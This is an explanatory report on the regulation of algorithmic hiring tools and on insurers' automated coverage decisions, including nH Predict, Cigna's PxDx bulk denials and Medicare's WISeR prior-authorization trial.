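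Connecticut's SB 5, enacted as the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), has since October 2026 barred employers accused of discrimination from arguing in their defence that software made the decision. It does not make any new kind of hiring decision illegal. The state's civil-rights commission or a court may consider an employer's bias testing, including how recent it was, what it found and what the employer did next. A company that finds a disparity and ignores it could therefore be in a worse position than its testing alone would suggest.

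From October 2027 Connecticut employers must also give written notice before a decision. The notice must name the product and state what data it uses, where the data come from and how the product assesses them. Applicants get no explanation after a rejection and no right to human review. The act applies to employers that "deploy" a tool on or after that date, and it defines deploying as putting the tool into use. An employer that started using its software earlier might argue that it does not have to give notice.

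### Cost, vagueness and tools that escape

Businesses criticized Colorado's 2024 act for its broad risk-management duties and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The replacement drops most of those requirements, but human review could still take a lot of staff time. In the pymetrics data, the software rejected an average of about 1,000 people per position. If a tenth of them asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the employer would spend about 17 hours on a single position. A notice takes little work once it is written, because Colorado lets employers post it publicly.

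Employers have a good case that these laws are vague. New York's law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so a company cannot estimate its fine. Colorado's law covers a score that is a "non-de minimis factor" in a decision and leaves the attorney general to explain what that means. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that rules are also harder to follow when they differ from place to place.

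Some laws cover more employers partly because their wording is vague, though. New York's precise test lets an employer avoid an audit by adjusting the weight it gives a score. Colorado's looser test would cover the employer that weights a score at 35 percent, and Connecticut's most likely would too.

Colorado's act also leaves gaps because it excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarize or organize information for human review. If a language model leaves the licence out of its summary of a nurse's résumé, the omission could determine the outcome as surely as a low score would, but the employer could argue that the act does not apply.

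### The federal retreat from disparate impact

State laws matter more now because the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the ban on disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate this kind of liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC, which had already withdrawn its guidance on AI, then decided to close by 30 September 2025 almost all pending charges based solely on disparate impact (Paretti, *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*). People whose charges it closed can still sue, but they have to pay for their own lawyers and statisticians.

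In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel challenged the theory of disparate-impact liability itself. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that an unequal result should create liability only when it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability.

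Title VII allows an employer to defend a practice that is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Under the memo's interpretation, the practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The hospital chain that raised its cut-off to have fewer applications to read would probably meet that test, because saving staff time is a business purpose. Under the memo, plaintiffs must also show that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller disparity.

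The memo's central argument is that fear of disparate-impact suits pushes employers into deciding by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was unlawful discrimination. The argument has some force for hiring software, since a vendor that adjusts a model until every group passes at the same rate is also taking race into account. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the memo does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring warns that employers can still lose disparate-impact suits.

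Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected to the agency's retreat because AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the memo a risk to employers. Companies now have to decide whether to keep testing for bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). An employer that changes a tool because of its racial results could face a claim of intentional discrimination. But if it stops testing, it would violate Local Law 144 if the law covers its tool, and it would lose evidence that could help it in California or Connecticut.

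The federal government is also moving to remove data and standards that audits rely on. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Local Law 144 takes its categories from those reports, so New York may have to define its own. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

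### Attempts to override state AI laws

In December 2025 Trump signed another executive order, this one against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and criticized Colorado's 2024 act by name. An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

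The more immediate threat to Colorado came from Elon Musk's xAI, which sued over the 2024 act. The lawsuit could still delay the act's replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). If Congress or the courts overrode AI-specific laws, applicants would probably lose notices and audits first. General state discrimination laws apply to a rejection whether or not an employer used software.

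### The European Union's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

The act places most duties on the vendor. Before selling the product, the vendor must manage risks, check its training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. New York puts the duty on the employer, which usually rents the software and cannot inspect the model. European employers will also have to assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about its use. A rejected applicant will be able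 to ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The definition is harder to avoid than New York's. A system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people, as software that scores applicants on their traits does. The duties also generally do not apply to a system on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly, so the postponement gives vendors 16 more months to sell products that may remain exempt.

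## Predicting when post-acute care should end

When an insurer stops paying for a nursing-home stay, the patient must go home or pay the bill themselves, sometimes with two days' notice. In lawsuits against two of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, patients allege that a forecasting program called nH Predict was in effect making the decision to stop paying.

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, which manages post-acute care for several insurers. naviHealth started managing it for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and a subsidiary of UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020. About 2,000 care coordinators and 122 physicians work at naviHealth, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing that contains the company's fullest account of how it uses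 nH Predict.

### From patient details to a notice

Suppose an 84-year-old woman who lives alone breaks her hip and enters a nursing home for rehabilitation. The program needs her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which relies here on reporting by the health news site STAT. It compares her with similar people in a database of six million past patients.

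The result is a report with an estimated length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth says the report also estimates how much therapy she will need, how far she will recover, how much help she will need at home and how likely she is to return to hospital.

A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, then uses the forecast to plan her discharge. If she is forecast to leave on day 17, the coordinator can arrange home care and order safety equipment before then. The forecast also helps the coordinator set dates for reviewing whether she still needs to be in the nursing home. On each date, the coordinator collects her records and either approves more days or refers the case to a naviHealth physician, called a medical director. Coordinators may not deny care themselves.

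The medical director compares the patient's records with Medicare's criteria. Medicare pays for a nursing-home stay only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only there. Someone who could have therapy at home doesn't qualify, even if she is far from recovered. If the medical director decides that the patient doesn't meet the criteria, she receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, but she gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals.

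### An accurate average and a slow recovery

Suppose ten earlier patients like her needed 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18, 25 and 36 days of care. They averaged 17 days, so the program predicts 17 days for each of the next ten. If those ten need the same numbers of days as the earlier group, the forecast is exactly right on average and an insurer could safely budget with it, even though no patient in either group needs exactly 17 days.

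If the insurer stopped paying for everyone after day 17, the seven patients who had already gone home would lose nothing, but the other three would lose 1, 8 and 19 days of care they needed. At $500 a day, the insurer would save $14,000.

By day 17 the forecast is also out of date. The three patients who are still in the nursing home need 26 days on average, because everyone who recovered quickly has left. If a patient still cannot walk on day 17, that is better evidence of how much care she needs than anything staff entered on the day she arrived. Medicare addresses this problem by requiring insurers to consider individual circumstances, which a later section covers.

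The error can grow over time if a program learns from shortened stays. Cutting off payment for the three slow patients would reduce the average stay to 14.2 days. A program that learned from those stays would predict 14.2 days for the next group, although the patients' needs had not changed. Whether this happens with nH Predict depends on how naviHealth handles data from stays that ended because payment stopped.

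The forecast can still be useful. A family told that eight out of ten similar patients go home within 18 days can prepare for that, and a range would also show them that some patients take twice as long.

### How closely staff followed the forecast

UnitedHealth states in its memorandum that naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care, and that its medical directors decide "without relying on nH Predict". A naviHealth spokesperson, Aaron Albright, had earlier said in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* that the tool does not make coverage decisions and that its predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only".

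STAT reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman obtained records of a case that is hard to reconcile with this. The records show that a naviHealth medical director cited the program's estimate of 16.6 days in asserting that a patient named Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer denied payment two days later. The director also asserted that Walter had sufficiently recovered, so the citation does not prove that the director relied on the estimate. Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealthcare, but the director worked for the same naviHealth.

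STAT also reported that naviHealth required case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the days the program projected, and later within 1 percent (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). Employees who departed from the projections risked losing their jobs, according to STAT's summary of the series (Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*). UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told the reporters that the algorithm was only a guide.

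The harm such a target does depends on how managers apply it. STAT called it an overall target, and if the forecasts were accurate, managers could meet it across thousands of patients without cutting anyone's care short, because quick recoveries would offset slow ones. They offset each other less reliably among a single coordinator's patients. The ten patients above need 170 days in total, so a 1 percent target leaves a margin of 1.7 days. If the patient who needed 10 days had needed 36, as another did, the total would have been 196 days, 15 percent over the projection. A coordinator judged on those ten patients would have a strong reason to refer someone to a medical director early.

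Ross said in Marketplace's *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care?* that insurers were denying coverage "in concert with that projected length of stay". That pattern fits both the critics' account and UnitedHealth's. If coordinators use the prediction to choose review dates, denials will cluster around the predicted discharge date even when the medical director never sees the prediction. The software would still affect patients then, because an earlier review gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying.

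### The patients in Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The main lawsuit began in November 2023 in federal court in Minnesota. The amended complaint of April 2024 gives accounts of eight patients, and everything in them is an allegation.

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. He had to wait weeks for the bones to heal before starting physical therapy. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying on 20 July, after about two and a half weeks of therapy, and told him that more days in the nursing home were not medically necessary. His therapist's notes still described "Paralysis/Weakness". His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for the nursing home until he died there a year later.

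Glennette Kell could not walk because surgeons had fixed her leg in a frame with four pins. UnitedHealthcare ended her coverage after about two weeks. An independent reviewer reversed that decision on 27 September 2023, a day after the insurer had sent her a second denial. The reviewer upheld a later denial in October, and she paid about $10,000 to stay.

Jackie Martin, who had fractured his back, won two appeals in May 2023 and then received a third notice. He went home without appealing again and died four days later. William Hull never entered a nursing home because UnitedHealthcare refused prior authorization after his heart attack. He had a major stroke at home four days after leaving hospital.

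These patients were frail, so the order of events doesn't prove that losing coverage caused a stroke or a death. Their stories also don't include nH Predict's forecasts for them. The complaint alleges that employees refuse to release the forecasts and call them proprietary. Independent reviewers rejected several of the patients' appeals, which suggests that at least some denials were defensible under Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth also disputes some details. For example, the complaint describes a refusal to authorize inpatient rehabilitation for Frank Perry, but the company says its records show that naviHealth approved the request.

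The complaint's best-known figure, a 90 percent error rate for nH Predict, is an allegation about how often patients win appeals. A later section examines this figure.

By August 2026, six of the eight patients had died. The caption of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) lists representatives for the estates of Hull and Carol Clemens, two patients who were alive when they joined the suit.

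### The promise that physicians would decide

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the patients' seven claims. Federal Medicare law overrides state law on subjects it already regulates, including how insurers decide on coverage. Claims that UnitedHealthcare had acted unreasonably could not go forward because they would have required the court to judge those decisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

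Two claims survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents state that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. Tunheim reasoned that a court could use the company's own documents to decide whether it had kept that promise, and would not have to question Medicare's rules.

The case therefore depends on whether physicians or software made the decisions. UnitedHealthcare could win even if nH Predict forecasts badly, as long as physicians really decided, and it could lose even if a patient no longer needed nursing care, if software took the physician's place. The hardest situation for the court would be a physician who signed the denial after only a brief look at the file, perhaps under pressure to match the forecast. The physician would formally have made the decision, but automation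 bias or a performance target may have determined it.

Tunheim also excused the patients from finishing Medicare's four-level appeals process, which people must normally complete before they sue. He relied on allegations that UnitedHealthcare sends a new denial whenever a patient wins, and that it pays the few claims that get far enough to reach a court. At this stage he had to assume that both allegations were true.

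### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth then offered documents on how it had used nH Predict since July 2019 but objected to most of the patients' other requests for evidence. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted at least part of what the patients sought in each of the seven disputed categories (*Order*, 2026).

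UnitedHealth must produce documents on the program's purpose, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, and on any savings in post-acute care that the company expected from buying naviHealth. It must also hand over records of government investigations and of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the program. Many of the documents go back to 2017, so the patients can compare practice before and after nH Predict came into use.

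Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors. These records may matter most, because if managers enforced a 1 percent target, evidence of it should appear there. The company must also identify the staff involved in issuing notices to 300 members, which gives the patients' lawyers witnesses beyond the eight original cases.

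They need that evidence because so far they have relied heavily on other people's investigations. When asked in 2025 for the basis of their allegations, they listed STAT's articles, a Senate inquiry, three former naviHealth employees and conversations with more than 150 people who believed that the program had affected them. The former employees, one of whom was a medical director, can describe what they saw at work, but few patients would know how naviHealth decided to deny them coverage.

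Elkins refused to order disclosure of nH Predict's source code, rules and underlying data, which she considered irrelevant to a contract claim. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in its commentary *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, takes the ruling as a sign that courts may order companies to reveal the inner workings of such tools. The order only partly supports that view, because it should reveal a great deal about how people used the program, but the patients will not be able to test its forecasts themselves.

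Even so, they obtained far more than the applicants suing Workday did. Workday could argue that its customers controlled the applicant data, whereas UnitedHealth owns both the insurer and the company that built the software.

### The dispute over damages

On 10 August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect replace a price a regulator has approved. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to the federal agency that runs Medicare, and those bids help determine members' premiums.

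The defence matters because the patients' main theory of their losses is that they overpaid for insurance that promised decisions by physicians. Kell paid $130 a month. If the same plan without that promise was worth $110, she overpaid by $20 a month, whatever happened to her leg. This theory makes it easier for patients to sue as a group, since nobody has to work out how many days of care each member needed. It also leaves them open to the argument that a court would be setting a new price for the insurance.

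A week later, the patients' lawyers responded in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026). They argue that UnitedHealth had known about the overpayment theory since 2023 and was more than a year past the deadline for changing its defence. They also say it is contested whether the doctrine applies to the patients' claims, which concern the company's alleged failure to provide the decision process it had promised. They point out that some courts have distinguished such claims from challenges to an approved price. UnitedHealth says it understood the theory only in April 2026 and can raise the doctrine even without changing its formal answer.

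The schedule in that filing sets 31 December 2026 as the date for class certification. When the two sides filed these papers, no court had decided whether nH Predict or a physician ended anyone's coverage.

### Humana and the Senate's figures

Humana faces a similar suit, Barrows v. Humana, which Georgetown Law's *Award damages to plaintiffs*, a list of health-care cases, lists as pending in federal court in Kentucky. JoAnne Barrows, who was 86, alleges that Humana used nH Predict to end her nursing-home coverage after two weeks, although her doctor had told her to keep weight off an injured leg for six weeks. Humana responded in 2023 that it keeps a person involved whenever it uses AI and that only physicians make adverse coverage decisions.

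The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined both companies and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. Its majority staff published the results in October 2024 as *Refusal of Recovery*. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute prior authorization requests rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. That year, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each denied post-acute requests at about three times their overall rate. Humana's post-acute denial rate was more than 16 times its overall rate, partly because it seldom denied other requests. The companies disputed the report, and UnitedHealth said the report ignored Medicare's demand for closer scrutiny of post-acute care.

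These figures come from the insurers' own records, so they are good evidence that denials were common and, at UnitedHealthcare, rising. They are much weaker evidence about nH Predict, because they count requests refused before a stay began, while the main dispute over the program is about stays already under way. UnitedHealth says its coordinators have not used nH Predict in prior authorization since May 2023, so they may have done so during the years the Senate staff studied. But the totals also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where the company says it has never used the program.

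The timing also shows that the introduction of nH Predict alone cannot explain the rise in UnitedHealthcare's denial rate. Elkins cited the report as showing that the rate more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, but the rate was still 10.9 percent in 2020, when the program was already in use. Insurers had also relaxed some authorization rules early in the pandemic, so 2020 may be an unusual year to start from.

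The Senate staff found more direct evidence about a different tool, software that UnitedHealthcare tested in 2021 to help its reviewers handle prior authorization requests. According to minutes of an internal meeting, reviews became shorter and the denial rate rose. The minutes attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If that explanation is right, the software made reviewers more thorough, but the minutes alone don't show whether the additional patients denied care needed it.

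## Bulk claim denials and automated prior authorization

Most coverage decisions concern a single test or procedure, and insurers automate them in two main ways. After treatment, software can compare the codes on a bill with a list and send any claims that don't match to a doctor, who denies them in batches. Before treatment, software can check a doctor's request and the patient's records against the insurer's criteria, then approve the request, ask for more information or pass it to a human reviewer.

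### Cigna's list of codes

A claim is the bill that a doctor or laboratory sends to an insurer, with a procedure code for the service and a diagnosis code for the reason. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify certain tests and procedures in a system it calls PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"). In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that an algorithm flags claims whose codes don't match the list and company doctors sign the denials in bulk without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

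According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for two months.

Bulk signing also changes which claims are worth denying. An ordinary denial can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars because a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list of procedures subject to bulk denial. Officials estimated this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is probably less than individual review would have cost. Cigna added the test even though the officials expected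 "a negative customer experience".

Cigna also estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. With so few appeals, the list can save money even if many of the denials are wrong.

The method works only if the codes are right and the list includes every good reason for a test. If a clerk enters the code for fatigue instead of the one for a bone disease, a payable claim can be denied. The same can happen if nobody has updated the list since doctors found a new use for a test. Nobody opens the patient's records, which might show whether the test was justified.

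Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

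Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine claims with correct codes, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care, though the patient may still have to pay the bill. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubted the explanation about speed because Cigna had previously paid these claims.

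There is good evidence that doctors signed denials in bulk, including Cigna's own spreadsheets. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, also said that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. There is much less evidence about how many denials were wrong. Muney said the system found claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and ProPublica could not establish how many claims were approved.

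Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that PxDx violates a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding. In 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead.

### From a request to a decision

Prior authorization is harder to automate than matching two codes, because much of the evidence is in doctors' notes. For example, a clinic might ask to give a patient a second spinal injection for back pain. The insurer's policy might cover the second injection if the first relieved at least half of the pain for three months and the patient has tried four weeks of physiotherapy.

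The clinic uploads a form and the patient's records. The software searches the records for passages about pain relief and physiotherapy and marks each criterion as met, unmet or not found. If the patient meets both criteria, the software can approve the request immediately. If it finds nothing about physiotherapy, it prompts the clinic for more information. If the records show the first injection didn't help, it refers the request to a nurse or doctor, who may refuse it.

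Each step can go wrong. The physiotherapist's notes may be in another clinic's system, so a patient who qualifies looks the same to the software as one who never had physiotherapy. A wrong code may lead the software to apply the rules for a different part of the spine. If the insurer no longer requires six weeks of physiotherapy but nobody has updated the software, it will still flag every patient who had four or five. The software can also misread a sentence, for instance by taking "no numbness" as a report of numbness.

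A human reviewer can catch all of these mistakes by reading the file, but will probably miss them if shown only the software's summary. Missing documents are the easiest problem to fix, as long as the software prompts for them before anyone refuses the request.

### Faster approvals and uneven denial rates

Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026) agree with the insurers' trade groups that automation could speed up access to treatment, but point to reports of inappropriate denials in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*. Since January 2026, most public-sector health plans have had to answer urgent prior authorization requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days. Private insurers have promised to standardize electronic requests by 2027, Undark (2026) reports. Software that approves complete requests in seconds makes the response deadlines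 much easier to meet. It helps less with denials, which some states no longer let AI issue on its own.

A 2024 federal rule required insurers to publish their denial rates for the first time in 2026. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports on KFF's analysis of the 2025 figures, in which rates ranged from 2 to 25 percent among major insurers. Across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid plans and the marketplaces where people buy their own coverage, insurers denied at least one in eight standard requests. The highest rates were UnitedHealth's 17 percent in Medicare Advantage, Independence Health Group's 23 percent in Medicaid and Centene's 25 percent in the marketplaces.

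These figures don't show which insurers treat patients worst. Imagine two insurers, each with members who need a total of 900 routine scans and 100 back operations. Both refuse 50 of the operations and pay for everything else. One requires authorization for all 1,000 procedures, so its denial rate is 5 percent. The other requires it only for the operations, so its denial rate is 50 percent, although its members get the same care with far less paperwork.

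The effect of software is even harder to isolate. If an insurer's denial rate rises after it installs a new program, the cause may be the program, a stricter written policy, or an increase in doubtful requests from doctors. To separate these causes, the insurer would have to process some requests with the software and others without it, under the same policy, and have independent doctors check both sets of decisions.

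### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, usually pays for covered treatment without requiring approval first. In 2023, less than 1 percent of its spending on Part B, which includes outpatient care, required prior authorization, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare, began testing much wider use of prior authorization in a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial will run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. KFF estimates that it covers 207,500 patients in its first year, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

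WISeR applies to 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, neck fusion, knee arthroscopy for arthritis, five kinds of nerve stimulation, treatment for impotence, skin substitutes for chronic wounds, and kyphoplasty, in which a doctor injects cement into a fractured vertebra. The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* lists all 13.

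For the trial, CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or overuse. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026), which criticizes the trial, explains that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to provide too many. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700 percent in two years, according to a government inspector, and the commission that advises Congress on Medicare has flagged kyphoplasty as overused. The USC Schaeffer Center notes that prior authorization could steer patients away from unnecessary treatment but also delay necessary care.

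One technology company handles the requests in each state. A doctor's staff upload records to the company's portal. The company uses AI to help review them and is supposed to answer within three days, or one day for urgent cases. If it approves the request, the doctor receives a tracking number needed for payment. Doctors may skip the request but then face a review after treatment, according to Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025).

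Software can approve a request by itself, but a licensed clinician must review every denial. CMS maintains that clinicians make all decisions not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. Automation bias could weaken this protection.

### How the vendors earn money

CMS pays the companies a percentage of the spending they prevent. According to Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the calculation uses "requests that did not result in a paid claim". Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* reports that the foundation, a digital-rights group, says the companies' share can reach 20 percent.

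At that rate, a company that denies a $1,000 procedure earns $200 if the denial stands, and nothing if it approves the procedure or the patient wins an appeal. It therefore earns as much from a wrong denial that nobody challenges as from a correct one.

CMS also scores companies on the speed and accuracy of their decisions and adjusts the payments accordingly. EFF sued the agency for records of the trial, which include a guide described in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Under the guide, low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. A company that lost 10 percent could make up the loss by averting about 11 percent more spending. The score is therefore a weak safeguard, although CMS can also withhold payments.

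None of this proves that a company has denied care to make money. But CMS had another option, because it covers the cost of reviews by the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims, whatever the contractors decide.

### Errors and delays in the first months

EFF released about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026 and more than 800 in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). The second release contains CMS's warnings to four of the six companies. The table combines those warnings with other reports covering the same months.

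| State | Company | What CMS, doctors or the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters to doctors or patients, according to a CMS warning of 27 February |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Portal due on 5 January still not working on 5 February |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | Denials that contradicted patients' records, according to doctors |
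| Texas | Cohere Health | 62 percent of requests approved at first, 84 percent after a physician's review |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and more denials than approvals |

Many of these failures had little to do with AI. In Arizona, Zyter approved some procedures, but Medicare then refused to pay because the doctors' tracking numbers had not yet arrived. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, but CMS went ahead anyway. Ohio's early approvals may therefore be no evidence of how well AI judges a request. Automatic approval didn't guarantee quick treatment, since one Ohio practice reported in March that it had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number.

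Genzeon accepted "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a hurried start and said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical reviews. According to Hanson, the release contains no written replies from Innovaccer or Virtix.

Doctors also described mistakes in the decisions. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, interviewed patients and medical staff in the trial states for KFF Health News. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, had written four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness as a reason to refuse spinal surgery. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a denial about the middle of the back. An Oklahoma practice said reviewers asked for images already in the file.

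The doctors suspected that AI had garbled or invented information. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, said he had not heard of any such errors. A careless human reviewer could also have made these mistakes, and a denial letter doesn't show whether a person or software misread the file. But Webb's case suggests that the required clinician either didn't check the notes or misread them too.

Friese told KFF Health News that Humata gives an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases in which the clinical data support approval. The other 12 percent of these cases also deserve approval by the company's own assessment, but don't get it immediately. The figure doesn't measure the share of all requests that Humata approves.

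Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to records released by EFF. In Texas, the approval rate rose from 62 to 84 percent, so more than half of the requests that failed at first later succeeded. Those patients qualified for treatment under Medicare's rules, so either their first requests lacked documents or the first assessment was wrong.

The final Texas figure is still below the rate in Medicare Advantage, where insurers fully or partly approved more than 92 percent of requests in 2024. Some of that gap is to be expected, because CMS picked services it thought doctors overused. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running the trial, said he expected such differences at the start. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approval rates to rise as doctors learn which documents to send.

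Sutton says the trial "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". He also told KFF Health News that only a small percentage of doctors commit waste, fraud or abuse. That raises the question of why the rest must also ask permission. CMS planned to start exempting doctors in July 2026 if at least 90 percent of their requests were approved. This could spare many careful doctors the paperwork, but only after months in the system.

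### What waiting does to patients

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington state, sought a steroid injection for severe back pain in February 2026. Virtix handles such requests in the state, and he received a denial on 4 March. He couldn't drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife. He received approval on 30 March, more than seven weeks after applying, and could walk again after the injection.

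Edgerly's story comes from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes WISeR. Her April report also includes a survey of 16 hospitals by the state's hospital association. The hospitals said procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange now took four to eight. In the University of Washington's medical system, decisions took an average of 15 to 20 days, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections.

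Hospitals earn money from these procedures, so they have a reason to emphasize the delays. But CMS records also show long waits, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson notes that the warning letters don't show what happened to individual patients.

Most of the harm that doctors and patients describe is prolonged pain. Ohio practices told CMS that patients cried while they waited for approval. Some patients also had to travel more. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned only at his first appointment that he needed approval. A hospital executive in Washington feared that patients would turn to addictive painkillers.

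Delays can also raise costs. Dorota Gribbin, a physician in New Jersey, said that one patient went to hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived. Medical practices already spend nearly 13 hours a week on an average of 39 prior authorization requests for insurers of all kinds, according to AJMC. Sutton acknowledged that CMS had also budgeted for more appeals.

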